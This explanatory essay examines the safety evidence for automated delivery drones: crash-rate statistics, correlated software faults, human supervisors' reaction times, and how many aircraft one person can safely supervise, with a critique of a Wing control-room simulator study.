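Swift's race results are much weaker evidence about safety. Of the ten races Swift lost, it collided with its opponent in four and with a gate in another four, so it crashed in about a third of all its races. That crash rate would be unacceptable for a delivery service, but Swift was still the overall winner because racing rewards speed and a crash breaks little more than a few propellers.

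A race course also lacks most of what went wrong in Arizona, Texas and Michigan. The gates stay where the designers put them and look as they did in training, and no new obstacles, such as cranes, appear between laps. Engineers can simulate the course thousands of times, but a drone flying over a town may meet each obstacle only once. What matters there is how rarely it hits one, and 25 races are far too few to measure that. Even if Swift had finished all of them without crashing, its true crash rate could still have been more than 10%.

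### The rule of three

Delivery companies have much larger numbers. Wing says it has "safely completed well over one million" deliveries, and in late 2025 FLYING put the combined total for Wing and Zipline at more than two million. Amazon told CNN, in a story that WSVN republished, that it had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026 and was flying nearly 6,000 a day.

The reasoning that limits a failure rate after clean software tests also applies to clean delivery records. If *p* is the chance that any one flight seriously injures someone, the largest *p* that would still produce *N* flights without such an injury at least 5% of the time satisfies

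*(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3 / N*

After *N* flights without a serious injury, one can be 95% confident that the rate of serious injury per flight is below about 3/*N*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A single serious injury raises the limit to about 4.7/*N*.

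Wing does not give an injury count with its total. If none of its million deliveries seriously hurt anyone, the rule puts the risk below 3 in a million. Wing's plan for Houston alone allows up to 30,000 deliveries a day, which at 3 in a million would seriously injure someone about every 11 days. The true rate may be far lower, even almost zero, but a million deliveries are too few to show that. To show that the risk is below 1 in 10 million, Wing would need 30 million deliveries without a serious injury, or 1,000 days of Houston at full capacity.

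Amazon's case is weaker because its record is shorter. If "hundreds of thousands" means 300,000 deliveries without a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100,000. At 6,000 flights a day, that would be one serious injury about every 17 days.

Crashes that injure nobody are more frequent, so their rate is easier to measure, but companies seldom publish them. The FAA told WXYZ that operators must report incidents involving serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Under that rule, Amazon would not have to report an MK30 that broke up in an empty field. At least two of Amazon's drones crashed on delivery flights in 2026, in Richardson and near Detroit. Two in 300,000 would be 1 in 150,000, but this is a minimum because it includes only crashes that made the news.

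No comparable figure exists for people flying the same deliveries by hand. The clearest statistics in favour of software still come from fighter jets, where automatic ground-collision avoidance has saved pilots who would almost certainly have died without it.

### New software and new places

The rule of three treats every flight as a repeat of the same experiment, but delivery companies keep changing their software. If Wing had spread a million clean deliveries evenly over 20 monthly versions, the newest version would have flown only 50,000 of them. Those flights alone put the risk below 6 in 100,000, which is 20 times the limit from all million. The older flights are still some evidence about the newest version if the update changed only, say, how the map looks. They are little evidence if it changed how the drone judges its height, as the MK30's update did in Oregon, because the drone's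 earlier successful landings had tested different software.

Moving to a new place has a similar effect. After Amazon began flying in the Arizona desert, it found that dust could interfere with its drones' height sensors. A drone that has made 100,000 deliveries in a suburb with buried cables has not been tested in one with overhead cables. This matters particularly for Amazon, which announced in August 2026 that it would reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, six times as many as before.

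If companies broke down their flight totals by city and major software version, and listed every emergency landing for each, outsiders could see which part of the record applies to the drones over their street.

### One fault, many drones

The rule also assumes that flights fail independently, but drones running the same software often do not. Two fleets could each make 1,000 flights a day and lose an average of one drone a day. In the first, each flight has its own 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing. In the second, a shared fault brings down all 1,000 flights on one day in a thousand, and no drones crash on the other days.

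After 100 days, the first fleet has lost about 100 drones, so its problem is obvious. The second has a 90% chance of having lost none. In that case, its owner could apply the rule of three to 100,000 clean flights and conclude that fewer than 3 in 100,000 end in a crash, when the true long-run rate is 1 in 1,000. For a fault of this kind, the sample is 100 days rather than 100,000 flights, so the rule shows only that the disaster happens on fewer than about 3% of days.

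Real fleets fall between these extremes. The two MK30s in Oregon switched off their motors within four minutes of each other, and the fault could have hit many more if the same update had been installed across a delivery network. GeekWire reported that Amazon stopped all its commercial drone deliveries in Texas and Arizona in January 2025 to change the software, although Amazon said the Oregon crashes were not the main reason. Deliveries resumed in April. Self-driving cars have the same weakness. According to the NTSB, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 after incidents involving school buses in Austin.

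Human pilots also make mistakes, but many pilots are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. A company can correct a software fault in every aircraft at once, while each pilot has to learn separately, but this only helps if the company finds the right correction. For example, Amazon was still flying drones that could climb into a cable a year after the cable incident in Waco.

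## Whether a supervisor can step in in time

Jim Brennan, the Amazon customer near Detroit, realised that the drone over the garden was about to hit a cable before it did. A supervisor with the same view and a "hold" button would still have needed time to press it. The supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and then the aircraft has to respond. The radio link adds a delay in each direction, as the picture travels to the control room and the command travels back. If all this takes longer than the danger takes to arrive, the supervisor can't prevent the accident.

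### Two seconds and ten minutes

Suppose a drone is cruising at 104 kilometres an hour, about 29 metres a second, when its camera first shows a crane 60 metres ahead. At that speed, it will hit the crane in about 2.1 seconds. Braking hard, at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 83 metres to stop, so it has to swerve. Moving three metres sideways at the same acceleration takes 1.1 seconds, and tilting into the swerve takes perhaps another 0.2.

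Now suppose the same drone is five kilometres from home, a flight of nearly three minutes, and a storm will reach it in ten minutes. The table gives a rough, assumed time for each stage. The times for the crane are generous because they assume the supervisor is already looking at the right picture with a hand on the controls.

| Stage | Crane 60 metres ahead | Storm ten minutes away |
|---|---|---|
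| Camera picture or weather report reaches the screen | 0.2 s | 120 s |
| Supervisor notices | 0.4 s | 30 s |
| Supervisor understands | 0.3 s | 60 s |
| Supervisor decides | 0.3 s | 30 s |
| Command reaches the drone | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Drone swerves, or flies home | 1.3 s | 173 s |
| Total time needed | 2.55 s | 413 s |
| Time available | 2.1 s | 600 s |

The supervisor steps in about half a second too late to keep the drone from hitting the crane. A link with no delay would save only a quarter of a second, so the drone would still crash. Onboard software that took 0.2 seconds to detect the crane and choose a direction would need 1.5 seconds in total and would avoid it. With the storm, the supervisor has three minutes to spare, and could take three and a half minutes to notice it and still get the drone home.

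Multiplying the time needed by the closing speed gives the distance at which a person or system must detect the obstacle. For the supervisor in the table, that is 74 metres. Drone engineers do the same calculation for software. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) estimates the times for detection, decision and evasion, and uses their total to calculate a critical distance.

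The same calculation can be reversed to give a speed limit. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) derives the fastest speed at which a small drone can dodge a pole from how far it can see, the interval between camera frames and the time its software takes to turn an image into motor commands. By a simpler version of that calculation, 60 metres of warning would let the onboard software protect a drone flying at up to 144 kilometres an hour, while the supervisor could protect one flying at up to 85 kilometres an hour.

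### Video and command delay

*ReDrone5G* (Mehmood, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured these delays on a camera drone in Sivas, Turkey, over an ordinary commercial 5G network. The video took 77.5 milliseconds on average to reach the ground station. Sending a command and receiving its acknowledgement took 98 milliseconds. A drone flying at 29 metres a second travels just over two metres in the time the video takes to arrive.

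The delays were sometimes longer than average, with the video taking more than 105 milliseconds and the round trip more than 150 about one time in twenty. The conditions were also easy, since the drone stayed within a range of 100 metres and within about 25 metres of the ground. A delivery drone several kilometres away, switching from one phone mast to the next, could have longer delays.

Engineers who study remote driving have measured more of the delay, both from the camera to the operator's screen and from the operator's hands to the wheels. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports delays of 193 milliseconds for the video and 306 for the steering, a total of 499. The camera and the vehicle's machinery caused nearly 400 of those milliseconds, so a faster network would have helped little. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*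 (2025) reports a similar average video delay of 202 milliseconds, measured by filming two clocks side by side. A drone has no steering column to turn, so it may respond faster.

Delay is a bigger problem for hand-flying than for high-level commands. A pilot who steers by an old picture keeps correcting errors that the drone has already corrected, and the drone starts to weave. A "hold" command is delayed only once, and the onboard software then steers using fresh measurements.

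### Bainbridge's ironies

The 0.4 seconds for noticing the crane is probably the least realistic number in the table. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants but also draws on aircraft. She wrote that designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operators also have to check that the automation is working, although the company installed it because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task" because a computer can weigh more information than a person, and faster. Nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, so a person can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

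People are also bad at watching for rare events, a problem psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand that moved in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Citing this work, Bainbridge concluded that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for much longer than half an hour to a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for rare events.

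When the alarm sounds, the supervisor may have little idea of what the system has been doing. Plant operators who ran a process by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Without that feel, someone who has only been watching notices failures later and takes longer to understand them. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and lack of practice makes it worse. Bainbridge wrote that inexperienced operators overshoot the target and swing back and forth around it, and warned that experienced operators may do the same after a long period of only monitoring.

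Automation can hide a developing fault. As the wind strengthens, a drone's controllers tilt it further to hold its position. The supervisor's map shows the drone in the right place until its motors reach their limit and it blows away. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should monitor such trends themselves and "should fail obviously".

Bainbridge also divided failures by speed. A failure that takes only seconds needs an automatic response, however expensive. If that is impossible and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the system. If the system can safely wait several minutes while people work out what is happening, they can shut it down themselves. For failures in between, well-practised reactions can give operators some time. Bainbridge noted that operators cannot switch off an aircraft in the air, so they have to stabilise it. A small multirotor is an easier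 case than an airliner, since it can often hover or land within a minute.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers have drawn the wrong lesson from problems like these. They treat variation in human performance as a liability, although their procedures and automation would rarely work if people couldn't adapt. This is a fair point when a supervisor has to improvise a route round a closed street, but it doesn't help with the crane, because two seconds is too little time to improvise.

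### Drivers taking back the wheel

Most takeover measurements come from cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles about drivers taking over from an automated car. It counts takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, though the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. If the drone supervisor took 2.72 seconds instead of one to notice, understand and decide, the camera would have to show the crane from 123 metres away.

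A warning designed around the average reaction time is also too short for some drivers, because most react fairly quickly but a few take much longer. Drivers also take longer when they have more time. In one experiment, they took an average of 2.07 seconds with a three-second warning and 3.47 seconds with an eleven-second one. Drivers can evidently hurry, but they tend to steer and brake worse when they do.

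Drivers have only begun to regain control when they first touch the wheel. Liang and colleagues compared how fast drivers reacted with the warning times that researchers recommended, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers made their first input after 2.65 seconds, and the recommended times left them six more seconds. A drone cruising at 29 metres a second covers about 250 metres from the warning to the end of those six seconds.

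### Ships as a comparison

Drivers can see the road and feel the car move, but people who supervise ships from the shore have only screens, as drone supervisors do. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) asked 32 navigators and gamers to supervise simulated ships. Each participant intervened twice, once when the automation detected a problem and handed over control, and once when the participant had to spot the problem. Participants did worse with 20 seconds to act than with 60, worse without a decision-support system, and worse when watching three ships instead of one.

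Participants were more bored after half an hour of passive monitoring than after five minutes, but the extra time only slightly affected how well they intervened. This is mildly reassuring about vigilance. However, half an hour is roughly when the attention of Mackworth's volunteers began to decline, and a control-room shift lasts many times longer.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments with automated inland vessels which suggest that takeovers will take longer than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. In 20 seconds, the drone in the example would travel nearly 580 metres.

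*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 ships' captains about being called to the bridge by a junior officer, which resembles a takeover from an automated system. In the most stressful case they could remember, the captains said they needed 3.1 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and had 8.1 minutes available. These times are recollections, and the 3.1 minutes include a walk that a supervisor at a desk would not have to make. The captains needed about as long in their most recent case, when they had 10.3 minutes available. They apparently hurried to the bridge every time and found out how urgent the problem was once they got there. Much like the captains, a drone supervisor who answers an alarm has to respond before knowing how urgent the problem is.

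### Experiments with drones

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the drone experiments, tested what people do after an alarm. It recruited 280 people online to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and analysed the results of 274. A sound announced each emergency. Participants watched the video for ten more seconds, then it stopped and they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions. For some participants, software had greyed out two, four or five of the actions as unsafe, but it always left the correct one available in the nine emergencies that counted towards the score.

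Participants who could choose between two actions did no better than those who could choose among six. Accuracy improved only when a single action was left, and then the person was contributing very little. These participants also felt less responsible when the drone crashed. None of the participants had real training, so professionals would probably do better. Still, 17 seconds and a clear alarm were not enough for people to choose reliably, even though the drone waited for them, while a real one would have flown almost half a kilometre in that time.

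In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied how people notice hazards. Eighteen participants watched four camera views from an automated car or drone on three large monitors. In the drone version, up to three other drones flew towards the vehicle from about 50 metres away at 15 metres a second, arriving in just over three seconds. Participants only had to report what they had seen. They rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone than with the car. This may be partly because the drone scene was busier, with 14 possible hazard positions at three heights, compared with eight at a single height in the car scene.

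Both experiments used one drone at a time, but participants in the simulator study of Wing's control room watched many at once. Some were late to notice the bad weather, and this was the slow stage of their response. If a storm is ten minutes away, a supervisor can be somewhat slow to notice it and still have time to step in.

### Stepping in when nothing is wrong

A supervisor can also interrupt a flight that was going well. Like successful rescues, such mistakes are hard to identify in real flights, but a simulator can show what would have happened without the intervention.

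In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation with and without the intervention and compared how much of the tunnel the robot explored.

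Novices stepped in earliest, often as soon as the robot paused. On average the robot explored no more with their help than without it, and some novices made things worse. Participants with more experience waited to see whether the robot would recover on its own, and their interventions helped overall, though in one tunnel the robot did better alone than with human help. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 and the most experienced group rated theirs at 6.8, so a company could not have identified the good supervisors by asking how confident they were. The most experienced group had only five people. Waiting is also safer with a ground robot than with a drone, because a ground robot loses only time when it gets stuck.

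Needless interventions matter more when real emergencies are rare. Suppose 10 flights in 10,000 develop a fault that calls for an emergency landing. A good supervisor orders a landing in 9 of those 10 cases, but also in 1% of the healthy flights, which adds about 100 needless landings. If one in ten landings on unprepared ground wrecks the drone, the supervisor saves at most 9 drones and wrecks about 10 healthy ones. If the supervisor usually orders a hold instead, and one needless hold in a thousand wrecks a drone, the 100 false alarms will probably wreck none. Holding also gives the supervisor time to look more closely before ordering a landing.

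### Trusting a silent alarm

A supervisor who relies on alarms may miss a fault that triggers none. Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system itself failed, and expected that operators would not watch closely after a long period without trouble. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty, 2021) is a review that also draws on remotely piloted aircraft. It links boredom and overconfidence in reliable automation to errors of omission, where a person fails to act when they should.

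An obvious failure may make people better supervisors only briefly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw the work of AI software agents, some of which contained defects that nothing on the screen pointed out. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. They were often highly confident after missing a defect. The numbers are small, and the task was not flying.

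Over-trust can come from experience as well as laziness. Suppose one flight in 1,000 has a serious fault, and the alarm catches 19 out of 20 of these. The alarm then misses a fault on one flight in 20,000. A supervisor who handles 40 flights a day and carefully inspects every one without an alarm will find a missed fault about once in 500 working days. Trusting the alarm's silence is correct on nearly every flight, so the supervisor learns to do it. A company that relies on people to catch the remaining faults is asking them to keep doing careful inspections that almost never find one.

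### How well the remedies work

Many control rooms manage by exception, meaning the software alerts the supervisor only when something needs attention. This avoids the half-hour limit on watching only if alerts are few and well ranked. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The system classed 87% of them as high priority. Heinrich and colleagues cite industry guidance that 5% of alarms should be high priority.

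Drivers take over better when they have more warning, up to a point, according to Liang and colleagues, but they may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Alerts can also use senses other than sight. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants sometimes wore a vest that vibrated on the side the hazard was coming from. They rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, even when they used the vest with the screens off, and they rated their workload no higher. But people can feel well informed and be wrong, and the experiment did not test whether participants could have avoided a collision.

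An alarm that also explains the problem should shorten the understanding stage. The ship simulations support this to some extent, since participants did better with decision support. The captains' experience is also consistent with this. In their most stressful emergencies, 27 of 37 found the junior officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms effective. An officer can answer questions and mention things the display's designers didn't think to include. But more information doesn't always help. In the US Army's study of handoffs, a panel explaining the software's estimate of workload had mixed effects.

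These experiments show little about how much practice helps. In the tunnel study, experienced participants intervened better than novices, but the researchers did not train anyone, so the difference may come from who chooses to work with robots. Bainbridge wrote that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, and recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, regular sessions on a realistic simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies rather than set responses.

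The most promising remedy is for the aircraft to put itself in a safe state and then ask for help. A draft code from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, requires something similar of automated ships. A ship that leaves the conditions its designers planned for must enter a predefined fallback state and alert the operator, who must be able to override it immediately. Christensen and colleagues built a system that acts until the operator responds. A vision-language model, a type of AI that interprets images and text, either chooses one cautious manoeuvre from paths that other software has already checked or keeps the vessel where it is.

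On 40 harbour scenes, the system agreed with human judges more often than distance-only rules did, and it kept the vessel further from fires. A trial on the water showed that the sequence worked from the alert to a person taking over with a joystick. The faster models responded in under ten seconds and were nearly as good as slower ones at interpreting the scenes. A ten-second delay is acceptable when a boat is approaching a diver's flag, but it is far too long for a drone approaching a crane.

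The simplest safe state for a multirotor is a hover. With three minutes of spare battery, hovering gives the supervisor up to 180 seconds to step in instead of 2.1. The drone has to stop first, though, and at 104 kilometres an hour it cannot do so within 60 metres. At 54 kilometres an hour, with 0.2 seconds for the software to react, it would stop in about 26 metres. Flying slower near obstacles therefore helps the supervisor more than a faster link would. It does not help if the software fails to detect an obstacle, because the drone would not stop and request a decision.

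### The test for a right to intervene

Giving a supervisor the right to intervene is useful only if

*time available > time to receive the information + notice + understand + decide + send the command + time for the aircraft to respond*

Response times should be based on a slow supervisor late in a shift, because an average would be too short in about half of all cases. The supervisor also needs information that shows the danger, whether from a camera, a map or an alarm. Without it, they won't notice the danger however much time they have.

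A supervisor would not have had time to prevent Amazon's drone crashes in Oregon, because the drones were only seconds from the ground once their motors had stopped. Near Detroit, a supervisor with only a map would have lacked the information to step in, however long the drone had hovered under the cable. A supervisor would have had enough time to prevent the second crash in Arizona, but could have used that time only if they had heard about the first crash.

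## How many aircraft one person can supervise

A supervisor with several aircraft may be busy with one when another needs help, which leaves less time to step in. The number of aircraft one person can safely watch therefore depends on how much attention each one needs and whether several need it at once. Companies and regulators express this number as a pilot-to-aircraft ratio, such as 1:20, which counts aircraft in flight.

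### The fan-out estimate

Roboticists use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to set it going again. Their example is a simple robot that travels in the direction its user chooses until it meets a rock or a tree, then stops and waits. Such a robot takes up this fraction of the user's time:

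*attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)*

If each robot takes up a tenth of a person's time, the person can run ten of them. Fan-out is therefore 1 divided by the attention demand:

*fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Suppose a drone needs one minute of attention and can then fly alone for nine minutes. The formula gives 9 / 1 + 1 = 10 aircraft. After attending to the first drone, the supervisor spends a minute on each of the other nine and returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

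This schedule leaves the operator no spare time, and the formula assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next in sequence without interruption from false alarms (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010). Olsen and Goodrich also warned that each interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to choose which robot to help and then work out what it has been doing. They thought this catching up was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were.

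A small delay of this kind greatly reduces the fan-out. Suppose every extra drone adds six seconds to each interaction. With six drones, an interaction takes 1.5 minutes and a full round takes 9 minutes, which is within the 10.5 minutes each drone can go between the start of one interaction and the start of the next. With seven drones, a round takes 11.2 minutes but each drone can go only 10.6, so the fan-out falls from ten to six.

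A higher fan-out is not always better. A robot that travels at half speed takes twice as long to reach the next rock, so one person can run more of them, but each gets less done.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, also use the equation in reverse to calculate interaction effort from a measured fan-out. If one supervisor has 100 delivery drones in the air and each flight lasts ten minutes, the supervisor can spend an average of six seconds on each flight. Manna's pilots could not work at that ratio because they check the customer's garden before every drop. If a check took 15 seconds, one person could handle at most 40 drones, even with no other duties. According to Blanks, individual flights at Wing need no human interaction. With an interaction time of zero, the formula gives no upper limit, so the limit must depend on the flights that go wrong.

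### When one event affects every aircraft

Suppose a storm reaches all ten drones at the same moment, and the supervisor needs a minute to reroute each one. The first drone gets help immediately, and the last waits nine minutes. If each drone can safely wait only four minutes, the supervisor reaches only five of them in time.

Enabling the drones to fly alone for longer in good weather doesn't shorten this queue. If each could do so for 90 minutes instead of nine, the fan-out would rise to 91. A supervisor given 91 drones would then take an hour and a half to get to the last one in the storm.

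How long a drone waits for help depends on when requests arrive as well as on the supervisor's average workload. Suppose 100 drones each need one minute of help every 1,000 minutes, which keeps the supervisor busy a tenth of the time. If the requests arrive independently and at random, a standard queueing formula puts the average wait at about three seconds. If they all arrive together, because one storm or software fault causes them all, the average wait is almost 50 minutes and the last drone waits 99 minutes, even though the supervisor is still busy only a tenth of the time.

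A single command that pauses every drone removes the queue, because the supervisor makes one decision however many drones there are. But the right command depends on the danger. Wing's pause command lets drones already in the air complete their deliveries, which is enough when a storm is 20 minutes away. Once the storm has arrived, the supervisor instead needs to tell all the drones to hold or land. A mistaken group command also affects every drone. Holding 100 drones drains 100 batteries at once, and landing them together may send them across one another's paths, as the pilot of the Orlando light show feared.

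In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, NASA researchers Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten pilots to supervise four simulated drones that were mapping a wildfire. In some 15-minute trials, one drone's battery drained abnormally fast. In others, bad weather affected all four drones. The pilots could use a single group command to send one, several or all of the drones home or to an emergency landing site. They rated their workload as low in both cases, with no significant difference. This is consistent with group commands working, but the researchers did not test the bad weather without them.

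Group commands have also worked with much larger numbers. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* describes US military field exercises in which a "swarm commander" directed more than 100 ground and aerial robots by choosing prepared plans. The commanders completed their missions, but their estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload for a few minutes at a time. During those minutes, a commander would have had no attention to spare for an emergency.

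### The Oregon State–Wing simulation

The experiment most relevant to delivery drones is Adams and colleagues' simulator study of Wing's control room. They tested whether more launch sites, more aircraft or common unexpected events would worsen a supervisor's performance, and they predicted that none would.

Seven of Wing's pilots took part, but the researchers discarded one pilot's results because the simulator settings were wrong. Each pilot supervised two simulated hours of deliveries around Dallas on the same day, with a break of at least an hour and a half between them. In the first hour, three pilots had 10 launch sites and three had 24, with a target of 25 to 30 aircraft in flight. In the second, all six had 24 sites and a target of 80 to 100 aircraft.

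Every hour had the same sequence of ten-minute blocks: normal deliveries, an encounter with one crewed aircraft, normal deliveries, an encounter with two crewed aircraft, normal deliveries, and worsening weather. The pilots were supposed to continue deliveries while watching the crewed aircraft, and to pause them when the weather changed.

The pilots wore sensors that recorded their heart rate, breathing, eye movements, muscle activity and voice. An algorithm turned these signals into a workload score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more meant overload. The pilots also rated their own workload and answered 18 questions an hour about the situation.

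| Average result | 10 sites, fewer aircraft | 24 sites, fewer aircraft | 24 sites, more aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Aircraft in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload from sensors (0 to 100) | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload from pilots' ratings (0 to 100) | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Overall workload did not change significantly or come near overload when the number of aircraft more than doubled. During the encounter with two crewed aircraft, having more drones raised workload only slightly. Adams and colleagues concluded that their results "debunk" the theory that supervising more aircraft harms a pilot's performance.

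### Does the study debunk the older theory?

Six people are too few to show that a problem is rare. If one supervisor in five would become overloaded with 80 drones, a random sample of six would include no such person about 26% of the time. The averages also obscure a drop in the group with the most aircraft, whose pilots had about 90 drones in flight in the first week of the study and about 62 in the second. The researchers could not find out why.

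The fixed order is a more serious weakness. Every pilot supervised the larger number of aircraft second, after an hour of practice. Many said the start of the study felt harder because they did not know what to expect. Practice could therefore have lowered their workload by as much as the extra aircraft raised it. Giving half the pilots the larger number first would have separated the two effects.

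The awareness scores are less impressive than they look. Twelve of the 18 questions asked whether, in the next few minutes, the pilot expected to change the system's status or expected its operability to change. The right answer was nearly always "no". The other six asked which crewed aircraft was behaving most erratically, but in four of the six blocks the researchers accepted any crewed aircraft on the display as a correct answer.

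The bad weather was the only event that called for action, and the one that would have affected every drone at once. In their first hour, four of the six pilots failed the awareness check about two minutes after the weather changed, usually because they had not yet paused deliveries, and three failed again three and a half minutes later. Only one pilot failed a weather check in the second hour. The average score was still above 92%, because most of the questions concerned moments when the pilot had nothing to do.

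Wing supplied the study's pilots, simulator, training facility and the staff who triggered the encounters, and it benefits commercially if regulators accept higher ratios of aircraft to pilots. The funding came through a NASA-linked research association. Wing's involvement made the study more realistic, and the sensor readings are harder to influence than the pilots' ratings, but an independent group should repeat the work with other companies' pilots.

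Even so, the main result is believable given how the pilots spent the hour. Nearly half of their eye fixations were on the display of crewed aircraft, and only about a fifth were on Wing's own map. They had almost nothing to do for any individual drone, and the study excluded the rarely used command to land one immediately. Fan-out would predict the same result, since an extra aircraft adds little work if it needs no interaction. The study therefore contradicts the idea that every extra aircraft adds workload, but it is consistent with the older theory that workload depends on how much attention each aircraft needs.

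Adams and colleagues also cite drone light shows as a compelling example of one pilot managing many aircraft. The Orlando accident weakens this example because it shows that one person can manage 500 drones only while all of them fly as intended.

The size of the area may matter more than the number of drones. Pilots with 24 launch sites clicked on their displays and consulted their reference materials 1,031 times, compared with 544 times for those with 10. But each group had only three pilots, and individual pilots ranged from 83 to 548 interactions an hour, so the difference may reflect personal habit. Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to vary the size of the area, its geography and the density of drones. The team does not appear to have published results from that phase, and Oregon State University's *Aiming for Safer Skies through UAS research*, from October 2025, summarises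 the first phase without mentioning a second.

### Fewer aircraft, more to do

When each aircraft needs more from its supervisor, problems start with far fewer aircraft. Another Oregon State team led by Adams simulated a wildfire near Sisters, Oregon, where each certified pilot supervised four large aircraft dropping water or fire retardant. The pilot had to arm each aircraft, order its take-off, answer radio instructions and reroute it around other traffic. According to Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, the pilots managed all four successfully even in complex situations, but their performance fell when other aircraft entered the airspace, especially when two arrived at the same time from distant places. The article does not say how many pilots took part or how much their performance fell.

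Wing's pilots also faced two crewed aircraft at once, some distance apart, and showed little strain. They only had to watch the intruders, while the wildfire pilots had to steer an aircraft out of the way and answer the radio at the same time.

*A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Monk, Rorie and colleagues) measured the same difficulty at NASA. Fifteen military drone pilots each controlled one, three or five simulated aircraft the size of a Reaper, a large military drone. For 40 minutes, the pilots sent their aircraft to circle over a series of targets, operated a camera and avoided other traffic. The display showed traffic from the viewpoint of one aircraft at a time, so a pilot had to switch to another aircraft before moving it out of danger. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018) adds the workload ratings.

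| Average result | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a lone conflict, aircraft already selected | 12.7 s | 12.2 s | 12.4 s |
| Response to the unselected aircraft in a double conflict | – | 30.5 s | 28.1 s |
| Conflicts that ended in loss of safe separation | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Targets completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Time wasted circling after each task was over | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
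| Pilots' workload rating | 32 | 66 | 76 |

Pilots responded to a single conflict equally fast regardless of how many aircraft they supervised. When two aircraft had conflicts at the same time, pilots dealt with the selected one after about 17 seconds and the other after about 29. The alerts came roughly 55 seconds before the aircraft would lose safe separation, so pilots had time for both. If each further conflict added another 12 seconds, pilots would deal with the fourth after about 53 seconds, barely in time, and the fifth after about 65, too late. This is an extrapolation, and pilots sped up when a more urgent alarm sounded. But five simultaneous conflicts would be a small number for someone supervising 100 drones in a storm.

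The number of separation losses is low partly because Rorie and colleagues removed the data of one pilot who responded extremely slowly and lost separation unusually often. This may be reasonable in a study of typical pilots, but anyone setting a safety limit needs to know how the worst pilot performed. Of the three remaining losses, one came from a slow response and two from pilots returning to their route too soon.

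The pilots with five aircraft completed the most targets but used each aircraft less well. Each extra aircraft added about 3.2 targets between one and three aircraft, but only 1.7 between three and five. Olsen and Goodrich suggested measuring fan-out by adding robots until performance stops rising. Performance was still rising at five aircraft, but the pilots said three was about the most they could comfortably manage. One called five "definitely the workload max" and recommended two-hour shifts. The pilots had to time each task with a stopwatch and choose the next target themselves, and they wanted automation to do both.

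### Models of 100 aircraft

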